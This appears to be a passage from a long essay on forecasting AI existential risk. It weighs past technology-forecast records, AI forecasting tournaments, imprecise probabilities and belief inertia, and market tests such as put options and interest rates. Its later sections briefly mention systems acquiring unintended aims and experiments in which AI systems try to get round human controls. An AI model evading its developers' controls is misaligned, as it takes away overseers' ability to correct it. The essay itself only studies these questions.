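Friedrich Hayek had been developing a more moderate position since the early 1950s, before Popper wrote his preface. In essays such as *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), he argued that sciences of complicated systems can predict patterns but seldom particular events. He gave the example of a ball game in his 1974 Nobel lecture. A spectator who knows the rules can tell what kinds of moves to expect and what kinds to rule out, but to predict the score he would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment. An economist can likewise predict that a strict rent limit will cause a shortage of flats, but not which families will go without.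 Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* explains that Hayek regarded such predictions as testable.

Hayek stressed that nobody could gather all the data an exact prediction would need. Scheall adds in *Lesser degrees of explanation* that the theory may also leave something out, in which case even complete data would not be enough. That is a serious problem for a forecast such as "humans will probably lose control", because nobody has a theory of advanced AI as well tested as the economist's theory of price limits.

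Cowen's defenders can also appeal to David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody has experience of machines far more capable than humans, so on this view a long argument about how they would behave has very little support. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume also warned against overly fine arguments and long chains of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning, which is much like Cowen's complaint about nine-part arguments. But Hume was talking about particular plans, and he goes on to say that sound general principles hold in the general course of things even though they fail in particular cases, which is close to Hayek's view. People also have growing experience of AI systems, though not of the ones they fear most. A Humean should want more experiments on AI systems and be ready to revise strong views, but has no reason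 to treat every forecast as equally baseless.

### How old forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale. The grades were "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

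About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave the highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, perhaps by satellite and "light pipes", and to the pervasive use of computers in business. They gave the lowest to human hibernation for months or years and to mining with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were good, compared with less than half in every other field. This was partly because Kahn and Wiener could project long, steady trends in the underlying components.

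Averaging the judges' grades produces a number even when a forecast is very vague. The judges disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which would come true in almost any year. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether 45% is impressive, because a forecaster can be right without special foresight by making safe predictions, such as that France will still exist in thirty years.

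The score does look bad beside Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, which could mean only that they thought most items had a good chance. Muehlhauser finds a clue to what they meant in the book's next list, where they described 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities of about 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have been more than 83% likely. On that reading, they expected at least 83 of the 100 forecasts to be right, and about 45 were.

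Other researchers have found similar hit rates. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else, and predictions of continuity were no more accurate than predictions of change. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by three science-fiction writers. Excluding predictions it judged ambiguous or near misses, it found that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right a little under half the time and Robert Heinlein about a third of the time. Excluding ambiguous predictions makes the scoring more clear-cut, but it also removes many that were worded vaguely to avoid being proved wrong.

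Two more studies have results more favorable to forecasters. Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) examined forecasts from government, industry and other sources, and recorded how much interpretation each needed before anyone could check it. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts were too early about as often as too late. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) asked expert referees to use published information to grade forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The referees judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those that produce physical effects.

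Fye and colleagues found that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, but it is harder to say how quickly accuracy falls as the period lengthens. Kott and Perconti's forecasters looked ahead twenty to thirty years and did better than Kahn and Wiener, who looked ahead thirty-three. Three extra years can't explain the gap. The two groups predicted different things and different judges marked them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of time. To isolate that effect, researchers would need the same people to answer the same kind of question over several lengths of time.

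The psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to measuring how far ahead people can foresee, though in politics rather than technology. For the research behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had 284 experts put probabilities on precisely defined outcomes, so nobody had to interpret vague forecasts afterwards. He later wrote that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported on an easier test, which covered things that change slowly. Experts had estimated in 1988 and 1997 how likely it was that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would move within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. So foresight has no single time limit, and people can see further ahead when the subject changes slowly and somebody understands what causes the change.

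Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives reason to treat all these numbers with caution. He looked for past forecasts covering ten years or more and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them, because most were too imprecise to judge, few came with probabilities, and most had no simple rival method to compare them with. This partly supports Cowen, since nobody has shown that people can forecast technology well over decades, but the same lack of good evidence prevents anyone from showing that they can't.

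### Forecasts about AI that have come due

Forecasts about AI are more recent and usually more precise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-range questions. In 2025 it checked the first results. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve by the summer of 2025:

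| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, and the best general forecasters did worse. Multiplying the superforecasters' four figures gives about 1 chance in 32,000, but that assumes the results are independent, and they are no more independent than the items on Nate Soares's list of conditions for survival. Anyone who underestimated how fast AI would improve would get all four wrong, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so the tournament doesn't show that people always underestimate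 technology.

People who expect very rapid change have made the opposite mistake. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research. When they graded its 2025 predictions early the next year, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own work after less than a year, but they did publish a result that counted against them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) says that an earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well.

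Surveys of AI researchers have missed in the same direction as the superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by AI models under human direction, describes a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. At least one of those medians must be badly off. The steady movement towards earlier dates is also a warning sign, because people who expect to keep revising their forecast in one direction should have revised it already. Sarma and colleagues add that too few forecasts have resolved so far to check anyone's calibration, that is, whether the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

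### Was Cowen wrong about AI before?

Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this kind of record against Cowen. About a year before Cowen's post, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was saying that artificial general intelligence could arrive soon. According to For Our Posterity, Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt and that, roughly, nobody could ever predict this. Then AI advanced quickly. Aschenbrenner replied "I've heard that before" when Cowen went on to say that nobody could predict existential risk either.

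It is a good retort, but someone who declines to forecast hasn't made a false forecast. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says that Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted at each new generation of GPT models since 2019 that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. If so, Pinker made predictions that failed. Cowen instead claimed that no one could know, and to refute that, Aschenbrenner needs people who did know and weren't just lucky.

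Aschenbrenner points to the researchers who built GPT-3 and wrote the main paper on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They had a method, spent heavily on it, and it kept working. Their success is strong evidence against the view that nobody could foresee AI's progress even a few years ahead. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that very many people had underrated that progress and that he had changed his own mind too. He also notes that Cowen had stressed AI's future importance in a 2013 book.

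Aschenbrenner's retort is weaker on the question of control, where he needs it most. He says that many of the people who foresaw AI's progress also worry that nobody knows how to control the systems they are building, so Cowen should trust them about that too. Their warning about current methods deserves weight, because they work with those methods every day. But scaling laws predict how well a model will perform, not whether a society can keep control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between its tournament participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. Aschenbrenner puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, while Soares, who also expected powerful AI, puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Such a wide gap suggests that foreseeing AI's progress is not enough to foresee its results.

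### Direction, speed and consequences

Williams describes a view common among people who work on AI safety, that within a few years AI will automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and that those systems will soon transform the world. Each of these predictions combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams is sympathetic to sceptics who accept how fast AI has advanced, but he thinks their best arguments count only against the claims about speed and scale. He also says none of those arguments is decisive, so these sceptics must accept that the view they doubt might be right.

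This is persuasive up to a point, but being right about direction is easier than Williams's title suggests. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He now looks right about the direction, but anyone who had planned a career or a pension around his date would have been badly misled. Speed matters just as much today. Williams reports that the length of software task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people take, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about 116. A government that prepared for one of these rates would be unready for the other, even though both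 forecasts point in the same direction.

The evidence on predicting technology's consequences is more on Cowen's side. Wise found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Software did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but nearly a decade later American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals, regulators and insurers also influenced how the software was used.

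Effects are harder to foresee because they depend on the choices of many people, some of whom have heard the forecast and are trying to prove it wrong. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting capability, deployment and social transformation as separate stages. In the survey they describe, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of human labour was 2116. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

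Even people who have changed their minds about AI's power tend not to predict where it will lead. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says he was wrong to doubt that AI would be the greatest challenge of his lifetime. Aaronson now has little doubt that the future will revolve around AI, but he still sees "enormous uncertainty" about what the rest of our lives will look like.

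Yet some consequences are foreseeable decades ahead. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators would rise into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. They were right, although nobody expected the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985. Molina and Rowland could foresee the harm because it came from chemistry that other scientists could test in a laboratory, and very little of it depended on how people would react, unlike the Reformation, which depended almost entirely on that.

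Pessimists about AI think they have found something closer to the ozone case, in which training produces systems with aims nobody intended and greater ability makes those aims dangerous. Even if experiments support the first claim, the second depends on what people would do as the systems grew stronger, including whether they would notice the problem in time and could still switch the systems off. Experiments can't settle that in advance, though those in which AI systems try to get round human controls can narrow the range of reasonable guesses.

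## Can a person have no view at all about an outcome?

Four people could each call themselves agnostic about whether humanity will still control its own future in 2100. The first has considered the question and hasn't reached a conclusion. The second puts the chance at 50%. The third thinks the evidence fits any probability from 10% to 90%, and the fourth refuses to give one. They would accept different bets and change their minds for different reasons, and it isn't obvious that any of them lacks a view.

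### Reaching no verdict

A person can easily lack a belief about an outcome without being agnostic about it. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman points out that cavemen neither believed nor disbelieved that the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but nobody would call them agnostic.

Suspending judgment also takes more than considering a question and having no belief about the answer. Friedman imagines a reader who starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in 1970, but drops the subject when the plumber arrives. He has no belief about it, but he hasn't suspended judgment either. Resisting belief isn't enough, because someone terrified of spiders may refuse to believe anything about their eyesight without suspending judgment, simply because she can't bear to think about them. Friedman concludes that suspended judgment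 is an attitude in its own right, a settled indecision about which answer is true. She doubts that any other attitude, including a middling or imprecise credence, amounts to the same thing.

On this account, a person can be agnostic and still lean one way. A juror may think the defendant is probably guilty but not yet have reached a verdict. Similarly, a person who suspends judgment about an AI catastrophe may think it 5% likely or 40% likely, and a government deciding how much to spend on preventing it would want to know which. Suspended judgment is a real state of mind, but someone in it may or may not have a view about the odds.

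According to Flamini (2024), Friedman argued in later papers that suspending judgment about a question means inquiring into it. If she is right, Cowen's advice is odd, because he wants agnostics to stay out of the argument about existential risk, and an inquirer would join it. Flamini also describes another sense of suspending judgment, a mental act that a person can perform while already believing an answer. For example, a judge who privately thinks the accused is guilty might set that belief aside until the trial is over. This sense fits Cowen better, since he won't argue about catastrophe but expects things to go well.

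### Fifty-fifty

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that you should assign a 50% probability to a statement you know nothing about. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses two words he made up. The rule is doubtful even there, because pairing a random noun with a random adjective from a dictionary mostly produces false statements, such as "teaspoons are jealous". And we know far more about "AI will cause human extinction" than about bloxors, because we know what the words mean.

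As with lists of scenarios, the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of a hundred marbles of unknown colours. If the possibilities are "black" and "not black", the principle of indifference gives black a probability of 1/2. If they are the eleven colours that have basic names in English, it gives 1/11.

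Fixing this by requiring equally specific possibilities is harder than it sounds, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed in 1989. In his example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and you know nothing else about it. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

| Quantity you are indifferent over | Full range | Range for a side of at most 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
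| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The three descriptions apply to the same cubes, and each divides its range into equal parts, yet the probabilities differ by a factor of four.

Forecasts of technology have the same problem. Suppose you know only that a new technology will take between 5 and 20 years to spread through the economy. If you treat every number of years in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 10 is 1/3. But you could equally say that it will spread through between 5% and 20% of the economy each year. If you treat every speed in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 10 years is 2/3. Somebody who claims to have no idea has to pick one of these, and picking speed instead of years doubles the probability that the technology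 spreads in less than 10 years.

Roger White gave the best defence of the principle of indifference in 2010. Suppose our evidence favours neither a cube with a side below 1 cm nor one with a side between 1 and 2 cm. Suppose it also favours neither a face below 1 cm² nor one between 1 and 2 cm². A cube has a side below 1 cm exactly when it has a face below 1 cm², so we have no more reason to expect a side between 1 and 2 cm than one between 1 and about 1.4 cm. That is absurd, because the first range contains the second and much more. This argument doesn't mention probabilities, so White concluded that the fault lies in supposing that our evidence is balanced in both ways, and that everyone has to give up one of those suppositions, whether or not they accept the principle.

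This saves the principle from contradicting itself but makes it much less useful. To apply it, you would have to know which description your evidence is balanced over, and somebody who knows that about the factory is no longer ignorant of how it works. White's critics can also say that the evidence gives no basis for comparing the ranges at all. On this view, having no reason to prefer either of two possibilities is different from having equal reason to expect each, and only the second would justify equal probabilities.

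### A committee of probabilities

Many philosophers who take this approach represent a person's state of mind by a set of probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Seamus Bradley explains this idea, which James Joyce helped popularize, by comparing the set to an imaginary committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If some members put the chance of rain at 30% and others at 60%, the person thinks rain is at least 30% likely but has no view about whether it is more likely than not.

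The case for imprecise credences rests on the difference between the balance of evidence (which way it points) and its weight (how much of it there is). Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while a second coin, which you have never seen, might be bent. If you had to express your confidence in heads as a single number, it would be 50% for both. Joyce thinks this hides something important, and would give the first coin 50% and the second the whole range from 0 to 100%. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that refusing to settle on a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant one.

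People who prefer exact probabilities reply that they can also represent the difference between the two coins. One more head will hardly change your opinion of the coin you watched, but it should change your opinion of the other a lot. They are right that a single probability can come with information about how firmly to hold it. But this doesn't explain why someone who gives both coins 50% might reasonably prefer to bet on the one she has watched.

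Elga criticises imprecise credences, but he came up with one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger stops you in the street and pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next thing will be toothpaste? Hardly anyone would know how to defend answering 40% rather than 55%. The long-run effects of AI seem more like the bag than like a coin toss. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether people must always judge one outcome to be more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, and argues against views that require us always to go with a best guess.

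An imprecise credence still contains a good deal of opinion. Even if the committee's figures for the unseen coin run from 0 to 100%, every member agrees that four heads in a row are at least as likely as five, and that the chances of heads and tails add up to 100%. Someone who gives a narrower range, such as 10 to 90%, also has to defend its ends against alternatives such as 12 to 85%. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that any model of belief simplifies, and that a rough range misrepresents thin evidence less than a single number does. This seems right, though it means the range is itself a rough judgement about what the evidence supports.

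### White's painted coin

White's 2010 paper also contains the best-known objection to imprecise credences. Suppose you know nothing about a statement X, but White knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He paints over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. Before you look, you are 50% confident that it landed heads. You then see that it landed with "X" facing up.

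The coin has now landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so each member of your committee must give heads the same probability as X. A member who thought X 90% likely is now 90% confident of heads. Your members' figures for X ran from 0 to 100%, so your credence in heads has spread from exactly 50% to that whole range. Philosophers call this spreading dilation, and it would also have happened if "not X" had landed facing up.

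This spread in your credence looks wrong for two reasons. Seeing a statement you know nothing about shouldn't give you any evidence about a fair coin. And since you could foresee that your credence would spread whatever you saw, it seems you shouldn't have started at 50%. Under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, people should already hold the opinions they expect to hold after learning more. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must either give a compelling reason to reject that principle or accept an exact credence in White's case.

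Defenders have a good answer to the charge that the side facing up is irrelevant. It is irrelevant only to somebody who gives X exactly 50%. Anyone who is fairly sure of X learns something about the coin by seeing "X", and a person with no view about X can't rule out that she ought to learn something about it too. They reply to Topey that each member of the committee obeys the Reflection Principle. The member who gave X 90% moves to 90% for heads if "X" comes up and to 10% if "not X" does, and these average to the original 50%. The committee's range for heads is 0 to 100% whichever side comes up, but the members' positions within that range depend on the side.

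So imprecise credences survive the objection, but they can let ignorance about one question spread to another on which the person had excellent evidence. How far it spreads depends on how ignorant she was, so the problem is worst for someone who claims to know nothing. If her committee's figures for X had ranged from 40 to 60%, her credence in heads would have spread only to that same range.

### Why complete ignorance cannot learn

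People who start out ignorant usually expect to learn. Suppose a new kind of machine either works or fails each time anyone runs it, and you begin with no idea how reliable it is. Statisticians often describe an opinion about such a machine with two positive numbers, a and b, and call it a Beta(a,b) prior. It works as if the person had already seen the machine succeed a times and fail b times. After y real successes in n real runs, the probability she gives to success on the next run is

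(a + y) / (a + b + n).

She adds the imaginary successes to the real ones and divides by the total number of imaginary and real runs. If a and b are both 1 and the machine works ten times out of ten, her probability is 11/12, or about 92%.

A complete agnostic has no grounds for excluding any values of a and b, so her committee must include them all. One member has a = 1 and b = 9,999. After ten successes in ten runs, that member's probability is 11/10,010, or about 0.1%. If the machine works a million times in a row, this member will come to expect success, but another with a far larger b will not. Other members start out almost certain that the machine will work. The committee's range therefore stays at 0 to 100% forever. Vallinder and others call this belief inertia.

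The statistician Peter Walley showed how to avoid it by fixing the sum of a and b, for example at 2, and letting a take any value between 0 and 2. Before the first run, the committee's probabilities still range from 0 to 100%. After ten successes, they range from 10/12 to close to 12/12. The table compares this with a committee of more stubborn members, for whom a and b add up to 20.

| Successes so far, with no failures | Any a and b | a + b = 2 | a + b = 20 |
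|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 10 | 0–100% | 83–100% | 33–100% |
| 100 | 0–100% | 98–100% | 83–100% |

All three committees start without any view about the next run. Those that learn do so because somebody limited each member's imaginary experience, which determines how quickly real experience outweighs it. Choosing that limit means taking a view about the world, because it assumes that the machine's past performance is a good guide to its future performance and specifies how good.

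Joyce considered, without endorsing it, a less drastic rule that would exclude members that start too close to certainty, but Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. Suppose every member must start between 10% and 90%. A member with a = 200,000 and b = 800,000 starts at 20%, and after 500 successes in 1,000 runs it has moved only to 20.03%. Other members that move just as little start at every point in the original range, so the range never shrinks.

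Joyce accepts the result for cases like the unseen coin. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he writes, because to learn you need some prior opinion about what the data would show. Vallinder replies that this would affect nearly everything. He knows his friend Jakob loves spicy food and has had phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A 0.1% chance that Jakob will eat it tonight is clearly too low and 90% is clearly too high, but nothing Vallinder knows strictly rules out either figure. If people had to keep every probability their evidence doesn't exclude, they would have no view about anything their evidence hadn't proved or disproved.

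One repair is to drop any committee member that gave the evidence too low a probability. Vallinder notes that the order in which evidence arrives could then affect what a person ends up believing, and that the committee might lose all its members. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences don't suffer from belief inertia. This helps people with imprecise credences, but not those who want to rule nothing out. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out that inertia can also make a person's beliefs depend on whether she thought of a possibility before or after she got the evidence.

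The same problem arises with whether humanity keeps control of advanced AI, though nobody can repeat that like a run of a machine. Suppose researchers get experimental results that would be 20 times as likely if people can keep control as if they can't. Someone whose range for keeping control was 10 to 90% should move to about 69 to 99%, but someone whose range was 0 to 100% should not move, because her committee includes members who started as close to zero as you like. The first person learned something because she had excluded the extremes and accepted the figure of 20. If she had also been agnostic about what the experiments would show in either case, she would have learned nothing either.

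A simple test for a radical agnostic is to ask whether they would worry more about AI if system after system evaded its developers' controls, and less if none ever did. If they would, they already have some view about the odds, though it may be very loose. Otherwise, they are claiming that no such evidence could matter, which is a much bolder claim than "nobody can foresee those futures".

### What a bet reveals

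The mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti thought people's bets show their credences. If a ticket pays £1 when some event happens, and you would be equally happy to buy or sell it for 30p, your credence in that event is 30%. On this account, someone with an exact credence will accept at least one side of any bet. If she thinks 40p is too much to pay for the ticket, she should be glad to sell it at that price.

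Someone whose credence in an outcome ranges from 10 to 90% will buy a bet that pays £1 if it happens for less than 10p, sell it for more than 90p, and may do neither at prices in between. If her range is 0 to 100%, she may do neither at any price between nothing and £1. So a person who refuses every bet may have the most imprecise credence possible. Her refusal doesn't prove this, though, because she may dislike gambling or suspect that whoever is offering the bet knows more than she does. For the same reason, Cowen can't tell much about what AI pessimists believe from their reluctance to bet on a crash.

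The philosopher Jon Williamson, who wants to keep exact credences, objects that someone who turns down all but the most favourable bets tells us nothing about her beliefs, and that we would learn more by making her name one fair price. Mark Kaplan replies that people will pick a number if forced to, but someone who says 0.8 under pressure may have no reason to prefer it to 0.7. Kaplan is right that a forced answer can be arbitrary, but it can still be informative if the person would never have said 0.1.

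Having no opinion about an event is a different state of mind from having a credence of 50%, and bets can reveal the difference. Suppose someone has no preference between £100 if an event happens and £100 if it doesn't. If the first prize rises to £101 and her credence is 50%, she should now choose it, because it is worth 50p more on average. If she has no opinion, the extra pound may not settle the choice, just as it wouldn't for someone torn between two careers.

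Refusing every bet can be costly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of an example from Elga, a person is offered two bets on the unseen coin, one after the other. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second does the reverse, so together they pay £5 however the coin lands. Somebody with no idea about the coin could see no reason to take either bet on its own, and so turn down a certain £5. Elga first argued that no rule for choosing with imprecise credences could forbid this, but later acknowledged that one can. An agnostic who knows that both bets are coming can accept them both without having any view about the coin, so she goes wrong only if she thinks that having no view means refusing every bet.

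Many choices can't be avoided. A woman of thirty has to decide whether to pay into a pension that she can't touch until 2060, and if she puts off the decision, she isn't paying in. We can't tell from her choice exactly how likely she thinks it is that savings will still matter by then. She may pay in from habit, or because her employer adds to whatever she saves. But if she pays in because she thinks she will probably need the money, she has a view about the future, even if she has never put a number on it.

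## Can markets or experts supply the probabilities an agnostic lacks?

Most people have no opinion of their own about whether a bridge is safe, so they rely on engineers. Someone who can't put odds on the future of AI might likewise take them from investors, who lose money when they are wrong, or from specialists who have studied the question for years.

### Cowen's market test

Cowen wants people who fear AI to show it in their investments. He argued in August 2026 that most of the bad scenarios would include a period of great worry well before everyone died. Share prices would fall, and anyone who had bought protection against a crash could profit. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such protection and, if the crash never comes, thinking of the money as a mistaken insurance policy.

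The protection is a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. He recommends puts whose fixed price is far below today's, because they are cheap and pay only in a severe fall. Suppose a share in an index fund costs $100, and a put that lets you sell it for $60 at any time in the next year costs 50 cents. If the share falls to $40, the put is worth $20, forty times what you paid.

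Challenging pessimists to buy puts is a stronger challenge than telling them to short the market. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and must buy them back later, so a sudden rise in the price can ruin him. Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* describes investors who think AI companies are overpriced but are too afraid of such a rise to bet against them. Someone who buys a put can lose only what she paid for it, and can keep the rest of her savings in shares.

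Cowen also argues that if markets are bad at pricing rare disasters, as some people say, the puts are probably too cheap, which is all the more reason to buy them. He gives pessimists little credit for owning shares that have done well, since those shares would earn a normal return even if the pessimists were completely wrong about AI.

### Why a pessimist might not buy

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. As Hindustan Times points out in reply to Cowen, whoever sold the protection would not be around to pay. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) makes a related point mathematically. If money is worth nothing to investors after extinction, the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on the futures in which people survive. A higher chance of sudden extinction therefore gives investors no reason to pay more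 for a put option relative to a bond that pays out on the same date.

Cowen answers that the crash would come first. But even a pessimist who agrees may find the puts a poor buy, depending on when she expects the catastrophe. Suppose ordinary crashes of the size in the example have a 1.5% chance of happening each year. She thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years, and that a crash would come first in half of the cases. AI then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a crash over 20 years, or about 0.5 a year. The put has a 2% chance of paying $20, so it is worth 40 cents on average, but it costs 50. If she saw the same 20% chance of catastrophe within five years, AI would add 2 points a year and the put would be worth 70 cents.

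So the challenge is strongest against people who expect disaster soon and with some warning. The others could still buy puts as insurance, just as people insure their houses even though they lose money on average. But they would have to keep buying for decades, because exchange-traded options seldom run for more than a few years.

The same beliefs can also be a reason to buy shares. The journalist Tom Chivers, whose remark prompted Cowen's post, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. On that view, betting against the market would probably lose money, and any winnings would be useless if everyone died. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia, which makes AI chips. They believe AI will transform the world and that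 this might lead to extinction, but only the first belief matters much to an investor. He says the opposite of their view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble.

Yglesias is right about what people who fear AI should buy, though he admits his reply is a little embarrassing for them. But if they hold the same shares as people who love AI, we can't learn anything about the danger from either group's profits.

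Share prices are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year and a company pays all its profits to shareholders. If its profits grow by 3% a year, its shares are worth 1/(0.08 − 0.03) = 20 times its annual profits. Now suppose investors come to expect growth of 8% a year, along with a 5% chance each year that everyone dies. The shares are still worth 1/(0.08 − 0.08 + 0.05) = 20 times profits. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, has answered Cowen with a valuation that he says gives the market's actual ratio of about 20 on pessimistic assumptions. But he concedes that Cowen has a better case on interest rates.

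### What interest rates can tell us

In January 2023, two months before his essay on existential risk, Cowen quoted at length from an essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish in his Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). They argued that the prospect of either utopia or extinction should raise real interest rates (interest after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die before then. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

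Economists have a simple formula for this, the Ramsey rule. In one version,

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of death, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30% it would be 31%, and with growth of 2% and a 10% yearly chance of extinction it would be 13%.

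Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for evidence that growth raises interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher yields on inflation-linked government bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the periods overlap and a correlation doesn't show what causes what. So they also examined how rates changed when forecasters revised their growth expectations, and used surveys of expected inflation to estimate real rates in 89 countries, with similar results.

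Because long-term real rates were low in 2023, the original essay concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and that they were either right or making an enormous mistake. If they were wrong, anybody could profit by betting that rates would rise, and the essay estimated that $1 trillion or more could be made in American government bonds alone. A pessimist, however, would need other investors to adopt her view while she still had time to spend the winnings.

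Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks most of the rise since the pandemic probably came from central banks fighting inflation, though borrowing to build data centres may have contributed. He takes current rates to show that investors are not confident that growth anywhere near 30% is coming soon, but he doesn't think anyone could tell from them whether investors expect 5% growth rather than 2 or 3%.

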